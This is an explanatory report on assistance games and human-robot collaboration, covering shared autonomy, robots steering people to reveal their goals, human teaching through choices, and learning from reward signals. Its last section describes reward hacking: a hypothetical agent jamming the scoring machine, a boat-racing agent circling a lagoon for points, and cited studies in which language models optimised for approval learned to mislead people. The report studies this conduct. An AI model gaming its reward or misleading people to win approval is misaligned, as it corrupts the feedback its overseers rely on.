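Because the robot also moved the arm, its inference could become circular. If it took the arm's path as evidence, moving the arm towards the cup would make it more confident that the human wanted the cup. Javdani and colleagues avoided this by updating the robot's belief only from the human's joystick movements.

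Ten people with experience in robotics picked up each object once with hindsight optimization and once with an earlier method, which predicted the most likely object and gave more help as the robot arm got closer to it. With hindsight optimization, they finished significantly faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021).

The earlier method gave no help at the start because it measured confidence by the distance to the nearest object. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping sooner rather than from considering several goals at once. A better measure of confidence might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

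Participants felt significantly less in control with the faster method, hindsight optimization, according to the longer account in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) (p = 0.007). One participant said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". Participants also tended to prefer the earlier method, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the earlier method) to 7 (strong preference for hindsight optimization). This preference was not statistically significant in such a small group, but it surprised Javdani and colleagues, who had expected people to like the faster system.

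The recordings suggest a reason for the mixed reactions. Some people who liked hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred the earlier method often pushed against the robot, which was approaching the object in a way they did not want. The robot was uncertain only about which object the human wanted. It assumed a fixed way of reaching each one, so it could infer the right object and still move in a way the human disliked.

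### When the next choice reveals little

An agent using hindsight optimization never acts just to gain information, because it assumes it will know the goal at the next step anyway. The same assumption can also make waiting look much more useful than it is.

Suppose the agent in the office-supplies game can put off making its batch while the human keeps making small items, but loses 5 points for each round it waits. As before, θ is either 0.8 or 0.2 and β = 0.2. Under hindsight optimization, waiting is worth 67 points, which is 72 for the right batch next round minus the 5 lost by waiting. The mixed batch is worth only 50, so the agent waits.

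But it learns very little from the next choice, so it repeats the same calculation and waits again. It would keep waiting until it was about 91% sure, which would take around 100 rounds on average and lose it about 500 points. A planner that accounted for how little it learns from each choice would make the mixed batch immediately.

The method suits the joystick task better because the human constantly gives the robot information. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* describes a robot that updates its movements 50 times a second. If the best movement is the same for several objects, the robot does not need to know which one the human wants. Once the best movements differ, the human's corrections usually show which object they want. To gather information deliberately, the robot would have to move the arm to wherever the human's inputs for different objects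 would differ most, even if that was out of the way.

### Setting up a revealing choice

In some tasks, the agent can get a more informative choice from the human without taking a detour or asking a question. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot should steer the work towards critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot should still contribute to the task while it does this.

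To find these points, the robot predicts how likely the human is to take each action under each goal. It then adds up how much these predictions differ between every pair of goals. If the total is above a chosen threshold, the situation counts as a critical decision point. In the pasta example, the total is zero when the next step is to boil the water and higher when the human has to choose between the tomato and the cream.

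The robot can make such a choice happen sooner by doing the steps that the recipes share. Suppose it is unsure whether the human is making a salad or a stew, which use many of the same ingredients. Once the robot has gathered the ingredients, the human has to start using them. The robot can then see which dish they want from whether they put the kale in a bowl for salad or in a pan for stew.

In this case the robot can help and learn at the same time. Gathering the ingredients is useful for both dishes, and it leaves the human with a choice that indicates which dish they prefer. A robot using hindsight optimization might pick the same step because it is useful either way, but it would not count the information gained from the human's choice as a benefit.

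The robot plans by simulating up to four alternating moves by itself and the human, considering only the five most likely actions at each point. It scores each simulated future by how many recipes the actions would fit and how much the human's response would change the robot's belief. It then takes the first step towards the best-scoring future, observes what the human does and plans again. It is not entirely clear how the two scores combine, because the published formula minimises their weighted sum while the explanation treats high values of both as desirable.

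Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulated cooking with 30 known recipes. The human and the robot took turns, and a recipe needed 18.7 steps on average. They also made two dishes with a real robot and one of the researchers as the human. The table shows how many extra steps each method took.

| Method | How the robot chooses its step | Simulation, average | Smoothie, real robot | Parfait, real robot |
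|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points | Looks for shared steps that lead to a revealing choice | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | Looks mainly for the largest change in its belief | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Critical decision points without history | Looks for a revealing choice but ignores earlier actions | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian delegation | Infers the likeliest recipe and works towards it | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

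The robot that used critical decision points guessed the recipe wrong until around the middle of the task, but it wasted less than one step on average. This suggests that much of its advantage came from choosing steps that were useful even when its guess was wrong. The robot using Bayesian delegation committed to early guesses, and its mistakes made the recipe harder to identify. In the smoothie task, the robot using information gain fetched an onion, which was no use to the human.

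The full method, which used both parts of the score, did better on every measure than either part alone. When the robot looked only for steps that fitted many recipes, it kept putting off the specific steps the dish needed. Looking only for changes in its belief wasted fewer steps, but the robot often misidentified the recipe.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Bayesian delegation was designed for partners who act at the same time. Ghose and colleagues adapted it for taking turns, but their version looked only two moves ahead. They did not test hindsight optimization, which also favours shared steps, so it is unclear how much the robot gained by steering the human. The simulated humans never changed their minds and followed the same recipe structures used to train the robot's recipe predictor, so real cooks would be harder to predict.

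The method does not require the human to cooperate. Ghose and colleagues also used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot tried to catch a human-controlled hider. In simulation, the robot caught the hider sooner when it steered them towards places where their next move would reveal their strategy than when it searched at random or chased them whenever they were visible.

### When to ask, wait or carry on

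Asking a question can give the agent more information than watching several choices, but it interrupts the human. In the office-supplies example with weak evidence, a clear and truthful answer would raise the expected value of the agent's batch from 50 points to 72. The agent should therefore ask the question if the harm from interrupting the human is less than 22 points. Waiting for one more weak choice would add at most half a point, so the agent should wait only if the delay loses almost nothing.

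The cooking studies also suggest that questions resolve uncertainty faster. In the 2025 study by Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, the robot that could ask questions made its last wrong guess 9% of the way through. With critical decision points but no questions, the last wrong guess came around the middle. The comparison is rough because the simulated human in the earlier study also began by stating two preferences.

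Asking questions is not always practical, because the human may be talking to someone else, have a disability that makes speaking difficult, or find the task hard to describe. Shared steps avoid the interruption, but they also determine which work is left for the human. Ghose and colleagues counted steps and correct guesses but did not measure whether people minded being steered. This is worth checking because participants in the joystick study worked faster with hindsight optimization but felt less in control.

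Once the shared steps run out, the agent has to weigh the steps a mistake would waste against the trouble of asking. Suppose the water is boiling and the agent is 73% sure of red sauce. Fetching the basil saves one step if the guess is right and adds one if it is wrong, for an average saving of 0.46 steps. Knowing the answer would save a full step, so asking is worth about half a step on that turn. At 95% confidence, it would be worth only a tenth of a step. The answer could also help with later steps, but it is worth less if the human's next action would reveal the sauce anyway.

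## How people choose when they know the agent is learning

A human who knows that the agent will act on their choice has a reason to consider what the agent will conclude from it. The option that is best in the short term may lead the agent to a poor decision, so the human may do better by picking another. An instructive choice is one the human makes partly because of what the agent will learn from it.

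### Giving up a little to change the agent's batch

Suppose θ is 0.49 in the office-supplies game, so the human values a staple slightly more than a paperclip. Two staples are worth 1.02 points and one of each is worth 1, so a human who chooses as if alone makes two staples. The agent copies the choice on a larger scale and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 points, but the agent makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

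To find every θ at which this sacrifice pays, compare the joint totals when the agent copies the human. Two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ, two staples to 92(1 − θ), and one of each to 51. One of each is the best choice when neither of the other totals is above 51:

92θ ≤ 51, so θ ≤ 51/92 (about 0.554)

92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, so θ ≥ 41/92 (about 0.446)

The human should therefore make one of each throughout this band, whereas a human who chooses as if alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The agent's best response is still to copy the human. If the human makes two paperclips, for example, the agent can infer that θ is between 0.554 and 1, with a mean of 0.78, so it should make 90 paperclips.

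Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that when an agent expects the human to choose as if alone, doing so is not always the human's best response. They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to choose in ways that help the agent learn, even if the agent's inference method assumes otherwise.

The averages below show how much this matters when every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The author calculated them from the game's payoffs, and they are not published results.

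| How the pair plays | Average joint total |
|---|---|
| Agent ignores the human's choice and makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| Human chooses as if alone, agent copies | 69.00 |
| Human makes instructive choices, agent copies | 69.27 |
| Agent knows θ from the start | 69.28 |

Watching the human adds 17.5 points, about 98% of what the agent could gain by knowing θ. Instructive choices add only 0.27 points more on average, because θ falls inside the band just 11% of the time. When it does, they add an average of 2.5 points.

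The result is different if the agent already knows that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the human chooses as if alone, the agent learns from two paperclips only that θ is between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean is 0.55, just too low to justify 90 paperclips, so the agent makes 50 of each whatever the human does. Watching the human therefore doesn't raise the average total, which is 51.10. If the human chooses instructively, two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.554, so the agent can safely make 90. The average rises to 51.96, close to the 51.99 the pair would get if the agent knew θ.

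In this case the pair can also get stuck at the lower total, because it improves only if both change. If the agent always makes 50 of each, the human has no reason to make instructive choices, and if the human chooses as if alone, the agent has no reason to stop making 50 of each.

### Demonstrating more than the best route

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested instructive choices in a larger simulated task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the task, and then the robot moved on its own from a random starting point. The reward in each square depended on its distance from certain known points, and the hidden preference was a set of weights for how good or bad it was to be near each point.

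A human who steers as if alone goes straight to the best area and stays there. In one example, this taught the robot where the best area was but little else. When the human took an instructive route through both good areas, the robot got a more accurate picture of the whole grid.

To find instructive routes, the simulated human gave each possible route a score:

Score = reward collected on the route − η × (mismatch)²

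The mismatch is the difference between the time the route spends near each point and the time the robot would expect, on average, from someone with that preference. A higher η puts more weight on informing the robot and less on collecting reward. The formula is an approximation, because calculating the robot's later regret for every route would take too long.

The researchers ran the test with 3 points and with 10, using 500 random preferences each time and comparing both kinds of route for each preference. The robot had significantly lower regret and estimated the reward more accurately after instructive routes. Its estimates improved more with 3 points than with 10.

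The test favours instructive routes in two ways. The regret figures measure only the robot's performance on its own, so they leave out any reward the human gave up on a detour, and the simulated human knew which inference method the robot was using.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied the rationality parameter β that the robot used to interpret the routes. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value, where a single choice is also most informative. At a very high β, when several preferences share the same best route, even a human who wants to teach cannot show the robot which of them they hold.

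### Choices that the agent interprets as teaching

In the grid simulation, the human adapted to the robot, but the robot did not account for the human's teaching. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where both adapt. In the paper's terms, the human is pedagogic because they choose actions partly to teach, and the robot is pragmatic because it takes this into account.

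The human in this model follows the exponential formula, but the value of an action now includes its effect on the agent's belief and on what the agent does next. The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using the same formula for the probability of the human's action.

This reasoning is circular, because the value of an action depends on how the agent will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the human values each action. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, finding a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other. The idea comes from a psychological model of teaching, but here the human wants a good result rather than a well-informed agent, so the human teaches only as much as helps with the task.

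In one example, the human wants soup, but the agent at first believes they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the human waits. Someone who wanted salad and knew the agent was learning would have added spinach, so the pragmatic agent infers that the human wants soup. An agent that assumes the human is choosing as if alone does not infer this from the same wait.

The table shows how often simulated pairs made the right dish when there were four recipes.

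| Pair | Human's β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Human makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chooses as if alone, agent expects this | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Human teaches, agent expects teaching | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Teaching helped little when the human's choices were very noisy. The comparison also changes both players' behaviour at once, so it can't show whether the improvement came from the human's teaching or from how the agent interpreted it.

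Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They first found a faster way to compute the best policies. The earlier method considered every possible rule for assigning the human's actions to recipes, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of recipes. Their method instead works out the human's best action for each recipe directly from the agent's plan, which cut the computing time for a problem with three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.1 seconds.

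In one example, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat and two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread and two tomatoes). In each round, each player can make one ingredient or wait. The agent starts with meat. The human makes tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need, if they want soup, and waits if they want a sandwich.

Making bread would be a weak clue because both recipes need it, although it might seem more useful than waiting. An agent that assumes the human picks at random from their recipe's ingredients would be only 60% sure of the sandwich after seeing bread. Waiting clearly signals the sandwich if the agent expects someone who wants soup to make tomatoes. It also leaves enough time to finish the sandwich, which needs only three items, because the pair can make the remaining two in the next round.

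Malik and colleagues then paired different simulated humans with agents that had different expectations, using four recipes and three ingredients. The table shows how often each pair made the right recipe when the agent assumed the human makes no mistakes.

| Human's behaviour | Agent expects teaching | Agent expects the human to choose as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
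| Teaches, makes some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Chooses as if alone, makes no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Chooses as if alone, makes some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

The agent's success depended heavily on whether the human taught, but hardly at all on whether the agent expected teaching. An agent could therefore benefit from teaching in this task without expecting it, though this depended on the rest of its model of how the human chooses. When the human taught, an agent that expected them to choose as if alone and make mistakes succeeded only about 75% of the time.

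### When one move settles the goal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which a single move can reveal to the agent exactly what the human wants. In their example, two blocks are already in place and two remain. The possible shapes include a wide one, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block and then the agent places the last one.

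Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the agent thinks there is only a 10% chance of this. The human puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape and chose as if alone would do the same half the time, because they could place its two blocks in either order. The side block therefore only doubles the odds of the wide shape, raising the agent's probability for it to 18%, so the agent puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape.

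Putting a block on top would not help either. The agent would then complete the tall shape by putting the last block at the side, so the human cannot get the wide shape with any move.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Let b be the agent's starting belief in the true goal, k the number of equally good moves for that goal, and m the number for the other goal. If one of those moves is best for both goals, and the agent expects the human to choose perfectly but as if alone, seeing that move raises its belief to:

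mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b))

Here k = 1 and m = 2, so the belief can rise to at most 2b ÷ (1 + b), however high β is. This limit is below one half whenever b is below one third.

The agent can avoid the ceiling by modelling a human who anticipates how a simpler agent would respond. If this human wanted the tall shape, they would put their block on top, because that would rule out the wide shape and make the simpler agent certain they wanted the tall one. They would put the block on the side only if they wanted the wide shape. The agent therefore treats a side block as proof that the human wants the wide shape and completes that shape, however unlikely that preference seemed at first.

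A game is "action-separable" if it meets two conditions. First, no two goals share a best teaching move. Second, when the human makes one of these moves, the pair does as well as if the agent had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in such games, one round of this reasoning produces the best possible pair of policies. The computing time is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

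The office-supplies game meets neither condition. Its three options cannot give every value of θ its own signal, and at θ = 0.49 the human loses 0.02 points by making one of each.

The proof also assumes that the human becomes perfectly reliable, which matters because one move may be only slightly better than another. In the block example, each correct block earns one point and each incorrect block loses one. Suppose the human wants the tall shape and the agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the wide shape. If the simpler agent has a β of 1, the human needs a β of about 15 to put their block on top 95% of the time. If the simpler agent has a β of 5, the human needs a β of about 880, because that agent would almost always complete the tall shape anyway and the human has little reason to care which block they place. These thresholds were calculated for this report from the published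 formulas.

### Learning a code over many rounds

Two players could also learn what each choice means by working together repeatedly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied this in their repeated game. The human's preference can change between rounds, but the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. The agent sees each round's reward, a number between 0 and 1.

They measure success with assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight:

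Assistance regret = α × best total in hindsight − total earned

With ten preferences and three actions per player, there are already about 1.6 million pairs of policies.

If α is 1, the comparison is with the full reward of the best pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably approach more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that reward, under the widely held assumption that the complexity classes RP and NP are different. They therefore set α to 1 − 1/e. If the best pair earned 0.9 per round, their algorithms would guarantee an average reward that approaches at least 0.57.

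If the human and the agent agree beforehand which sequences of human actions stand for which agent policies, assistance regret grows no faster than about √T over T rounds, compared with about T^(3/4) without an agreement. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these bounds work out to a loss of 0.01 per round with the agreement and 0.1 without it. The agreement helps because the human can signal a new policy through their actions instead of waiting for the agent to discover it.

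The method depends on the human changing their policy rarely and the agent adapting quickly. The human's algorithm uses past preferences to choose policies for both players, then follows the human's part. The agent learns separately which response earns the most after each human action. If the human changed the meaning of their actions too often, the agent would keep learning meanings that were already out of date.

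These results show that two suitable algorithms can learn to work together, but not that a person and an agent would, because the person would also have to follow the algorithm. The agent must also see the rewards, which it does not in the original assistance game. The guarantees do not cover a preference that changes in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn in that case.

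### When the two sides use different codes

An instructive choice can fail if the agent doesn't interpret it as the human intended. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who presses a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object. The obvious code is to match the colours, but the opposite code would work just as well if the human and the agent both used it.

The same is true in the office-supplies game. Suppose the agent makes 90 paperclips when the human makes two staples, and 90 staples when the human makes two paperclips. At θ = 0.7, the human should make two staples, which earns 63.6 points in total, compared with 28.4 for making two paperclips. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a pair that shares this reversed code averages 68.28 points, only about one point less than with the obvious code. But if the human chooses as if alone while the agent uses the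 reversed code, the average falls to 24 points, less than half of what the agent would get by ignoring the human.

Fisac and colleagues note that people often settle on the most obvious code without discussing it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this into their method by starting from what a human would do alone. A reversed code is therefore unlikely, but the agent may still expect the human to teach when they aren't trying to. The table shows how often the pair would build the right shape in the block example if the human wants the wide shape 10% of the time, the agent knows this, and neither makes mistakes. The percentages were calculated for this report.

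| Human's behaviour | Agent expects the human to choose as if alone | Agent expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses as if alone | 90% | 55% |
| Teaches | 90% | 100% |

The agent that expects teaching does badly with a human who chooses as if working alone. When such a human wants the tall shape, they start with a side block half the time, and the agent wrongly infers that they want the wide shape and completes that instead.

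*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that it is worse for the agent to expect teaching from a human who chooses as if alone than to overlook teaching from a human who provides it. Both mistakes can be compared with the case where the human chooses as if alone and the agent expects this. If the agent instead expects teaching, the result cannot improve, because the agent was already responding to the human in the best way. If the human instead teaches, the result is at least as good, because the human adapts to what the agent expects.

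When a designer does not know how people will behave, it is therefore safer to build an agent that expects the human to choose as if alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that an agent that expects teaching gives the human more control, even if its model of the human is wrong. The block example supports both views. The agent that expects the human to choose as if alone is right 90% of the time, but a human who wants the wide shape can never get it. The agent that expects teaching can build either shape, provided the human knows or learns how it interprets each move.

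Some instructive choices work even if the other player doesn't recognise them as signals. *Virtual bargaining*, a paper on social decision-making, gives the example of a goalkeeper who looks conspicuously at a defender before passing the ball. The defender can guess where the ball will go without realising that the look was deliberate, because goalkeepers normally look where they kick. But if the goalkeeper points, the defender has to recognise the gesture as a signal.

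Making one of each at θ = 0.49 is like the goalkeeper's look, because the agent responds correctly even if it expects the human to choose as if alone. Waiting to ask for soup, in Fisac and colleagues' example, is more like pointing, since it worked only because the agent expected the human to teach.

An agent may not have to commit to one assumption about how the human teaches. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) found that a robot chose better actions when it learned the human's teaching strategy as well as their reward.

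### Whether people teach

People change their behaviour when asked to teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two online experiments with about 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The other had to show a partner where the goal was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did.

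For two of the goals, some routes revealed the target earlier than others. Participants showing a partner took an early-revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. Those showing a partner did this more often even though any route to the goal would eventually reveal it.

In the second experiment, white tiles were always safe, but participants lost points on some coloured tiles. Participants who were teaching a partner walked over more kinds of safe coloured tile, even when they could have used white ones. They also looped back over tiles they had already visited, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10 in the other group. Neither group won significantly more points, so the extra movement did not noticeably reduce the teaching group's reward.

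Ho and colleagues then gave both groups' routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not account for teaching. It learned the value of the tiles more accurately from the participants who were teaching. Malik and colleagues also found that their agents benefited from teaching they did not account for.

A human partner might have learned even more from the looping. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tend to interpret repetitive movements with no apparent external purpose as communication. The study is about how people interpret each other, but it suggests a cue that an agent could look for.

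The experiments by Ho and colleagues don't show whether people teach an agent during shared work. The researchers told one group to teach another person, and the participants had no shared task to finish while teaching. In an assistance game, the human has to notice that teaching would help and then decide how much immediate progress to give up for it.

Malik and colleagues came closer to this situation in a pilot study in which twelve people each played four cooking games with each of two virtual robots. One robot was designed for people who teach through their choices, and the other for people who choose as if they were alone. The games had two to five possible recipes. Each game lasted two rounds, so the participant could not make the recipe without the robot's help.

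Across all the games, the robot that expected teaching did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Its advantage was significant in games with five recipes. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, whichever robot she was working with. This suggests people may teach even when the agent does not expect it. But the researchers had told participants which robot was a "student" and which was an "observer", so everyone knew teaching was relevant. Ten of the participants had a technical background, and each played only one game per robot with five recipes. Malik and colleagues describe the study as very preliminary.

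Longer tasks may make teaching harder, because the best instructive choice depends on what the agent already believes. In the models, the human usually knows these beliefs or can estimate them. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, note that people usually cannot see what a robot has learned. They had the robot indicate which action it thought should come next, so that people could notice a mistaken belief. They tested this with a virtual character and with a physical robot that used its gaze. The feedback helped people understand what the robot could do and could also improve their teaching.

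## The same task with only a reward signal

Suppose the agent in the office-supplies game never sees the human choose anything. It makes a batch, receives a score equal to what the batch was worth to the human, and makes another. θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and stays the same from round to round. This is the usual reinforcement learning setting, where an agent learns only from its own results.

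### Eighty-two rounds to draw level

The agent learns nothing from the safest first batch, 50 of each, because it scores 50 at every θ. An agent that starts with this batch could repeat it forever without finding out that, for example, θ is 0.9 and 90 paperclips would have scored 81. To learn θ, it has to risk a lower score. Making 90 paperclips scores 45 on average, five points less than the mixed batch, but each θ produces a different score, so the agent can work out θ exactly. A score of 63, for example, means θ = 0.7. From the second round on, the agent makes the best batch for that θ and averages 67.8 points. With at least two rounds, starting with 90 paperclips therefore gives a higher expected total than making the mixed batch every time.

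An agent that gets no scores but watches a human make one choice as if alone averages 67.5 points from the first round on. It makes 90 of whichever item the human made two of. Its average never improves, because a human who makes no mistakes would only repeat the same choice. The agent chooses wrongly only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, where the mixed batch would be better.

The totals below are the author's arithmetic. They count only the agent's batches.

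| Agent | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 82 rounds | 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always makes 50 of each | 50 | 100 | 500 | 4,100 | 10,000 |
| Sees only its score | 45 | 112.8 | 655 | 5,535 | 13,532.8 |
| Watches one choice | 67.5 | 135 | 675 | 5,535 | 13,500 |
| Watches one choice and sees its score | 67.5 | 135.3 | 677.5 | 5,557.5 | 13,555.3 |

The scored agent falls 22.5 points behind in the first round and recovers about 0.28 points in each later one, so it catches up at round 82. If the human's preference changed more often than every 82 rounds, the scored agent would have to gamble again after each change and would never catch up.

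The size of this lead depends heavily on how well the human chooses, because a clean choice among three options is very good evidence in this game and people do not always make one. If the human makes an instructive choice, the watching agent does almost as well as one that knows θ, and the scored agent needs about 173,500 rounds to catch up. If the human is noisy, with β = 1, the lead almost disappears. An agent that watches one new choice before each batch then averages about 55.6 points in the first round and 58.0 in the second, and the scored agent is ahead by the third.

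The score does not have to be exact either. Suppose the human says only whether a batch was better than 50 of each. The agent tries 90 paperclips. If the answer is no, it tries 90 staples, and if the answer is no again, it makes 50 of each from then on. By the third round it always makes the right batch, and it catches up with the watching agent at round 84 instead of 82. So most of the scored agent's disadvantage comes from having to act before it learns anything, and very little from the quality of the feedback.

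In this game the gamble loses only five points on average against the safe batch, but the average loss would be much larger if a wrong batch ruined the stock. A reward signal also requires someone to produce the score. A human who picks between two paperclips and two staples only has to know which they prefer, while a human who scores a batch has to inspect it and put a number on it, or at least compare it with a batch that does not exist. The last row of the table suggests using both sources where both are available. The agent can use the choice to decide what to try first, then use the score of that attempt to correct itself.

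### Agents trained to read a partner

A designer can also use a score during training and do without it afterwards. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained neural networks this way in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*. In each ten-step game, two players moved simultaneously around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only one kind was wanted, and it changed from game to game. Each wanted object earned the pair a point, and each unwanted one lost them a point.

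During training, a second network took the human's place. It was given the wanted kind as an input, but the agent was not. Neither network received any reward during a game. The training program used the rewards only afterwards, to adjust both networks. Because the wanted kind kept changing, the agent could not memorise it, and training favoured networks that inferred it from the partner's movements.

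Woodward and colleagues trained ten pairs and tested them on 100 new games. They then repeated the experiment with a penalty of 0.4 points for every step the partner took, which gave the partner a reason to leave the work to the agent.

| Players | Average score, free movement | Average score, partner pays to move |
|---|---|---|
| Partner with an agent that is told the wanted kind | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Partner with a trained agent | 4.6 | 3.6 |
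| Partner with a trained agent that has no memory | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Partner alone | 4.0 | 1.2 |

When the partner was penalized for moving, the agent earned 3.2 of the pair's 3.6 points. The partner briefly indicated what it wanted and the agent did the rest. Sometimes the partner did not move at all, and the agent learned from that too. The agent needed memory to succeed. When there was no penalty for moving, the agent without memory wandered about and never collected an object.

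Other behaviour appeared when the researchers limited what the players could see. When they could see only one square in each direction and the objects were all around the edge of the grid, the agent walked alongside its partner until the partner did something that showed which kind of object it wanted, then went off to collect objects by itself. In another version there was a single object, and the agent already knew the wanted kind in half of the games. The partner received a small penalty for moving, so it had little reason to volunteer information the agent might not need. The players developed a form of question and answer that nobody had programmed: when the agent was unsure, it stepped into the partner's view, and the partner then moved one step closer if the object was worth collecting and stayed away if it was not.

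In the last experiment, people replaced the networks that had been the agents' partners. The agents now worked from images of the grid, with lemons and plums as the objects. Ten people who did not know the research each played 20 games with an agent and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 points with the agent and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant gain. Agents paired with the networks they had trained with averaged 4.6.

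Most of that gap came from wrong inferences. In 12% of the games with people, the agent collected the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, the average was 4.7. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated as well with people as with networks once they had inferred the right fruit. This comparison favors the games with people, because it drops the worst of them and apparently keeps all the games between networks. The agents had learned the habits of one partner and sometimes misread a person who moved differently. In the experiment with a narrow view, for example, each pair tended to open with a step in the same direction, but the direction varied from pair to pair. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each agent with many different partners.

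Training was also unreliable. The researchers' first method failed 75% of the time. They designed a later method to be steadier, but with images, 64% of its runs still became unstable before they finished.

Woodward and colleagues did not test an agent that could see its score during the game. Such an agent would have been a strong baseline in their task, since the first object it picked up would have shown which kind was wanted, at the risk of losing a point. They still needed a reward function for every training game, which is easy to provide on a grid where a program can count lemons, but the human who plays with the finished agent does not have to supply one.

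### One policy or two stages

Reward learning, like an assistance game, infers a preference from human feedback. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two by when the inference happens. In reward learning, one process fits a reward function and another then optimises it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, and it can take account of what it will learn later when deciding what to do now. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites that work to support the claim that teaching and learning emerge as solutions to the game. Designers of earlier methods had made teaching an explicit objective.

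In the office-supplies game, the simplest consequence is a lower score in later rounds. Suppose θ is either 0.8 or 0.2, β = 1, and the human makes a new choice before each batch. An agent that fits its reward to the first choice and then stops learning averages 56.7 points in every round. An agent that keeps learning averages the same in the first round but 59.5 in the second, and its average climbs towards 72 as the choices accumulate. These figures are again the author's arithmetic. They overstate the difference from current practice, because developers can collect new feedback and fit the reward again.

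Some difference remains even with refitting, because an agent with a single policy can also plan around information it does not have yet. In the pasta example, it can leave the sauce until the human is free to answer a question. An optimiser that treats its fitted reward as final has no reason to wait. The single-policy agent also has no reason to ask questions whose answers would not change what it does, but a process aimed only at an accurate reward function would keep asking them.

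Keeping the stages separate has practical benefits. A designer can examine a fitted reward function before anything optimises it, and can reuse it with a different optimiser. A single policy doesn't allow this, because its estimate of the preference can't be separated from its plans. It also requires a model of how the human will behave throughout the task, including in response to the agent, and the planning problem is much harder. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to measure in Minecraft whether the advantages of a single policy remain in a large task despite these difficulties.

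Emmons and colleagues show that reinforcement learning from human feedback can be described as an assistance game in which the human sees two attempts by the agent and can only pick the better one. Under this description, reward learning is a restricted way of playing an assistance game, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

### When the score is wrong

So far the score has been accurate. If it can be wrong, an agent that maximises it may do best by making it wrong. Suppose the machine that counts the office supplies jams when the agent overloads it, and then reports 90 points whatever the agent has made. Without jamming the machine, the agent can average at most 67.8 points, so an agent that maximises only its score will jam it in every round. An agent that gets no score doesn't have this incentive to jam the machine.

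*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats all such cases as one problem. Each situation has a true reward and an observed reward, and in some situations the two differ. The cause may be a software bug, a faulty sensor, a badly chosen measure, or deliberate interference by the agent. One of the paper's examples is a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race. Emmons and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, in which optimising language models for people's approval taught the models to mislead those people.

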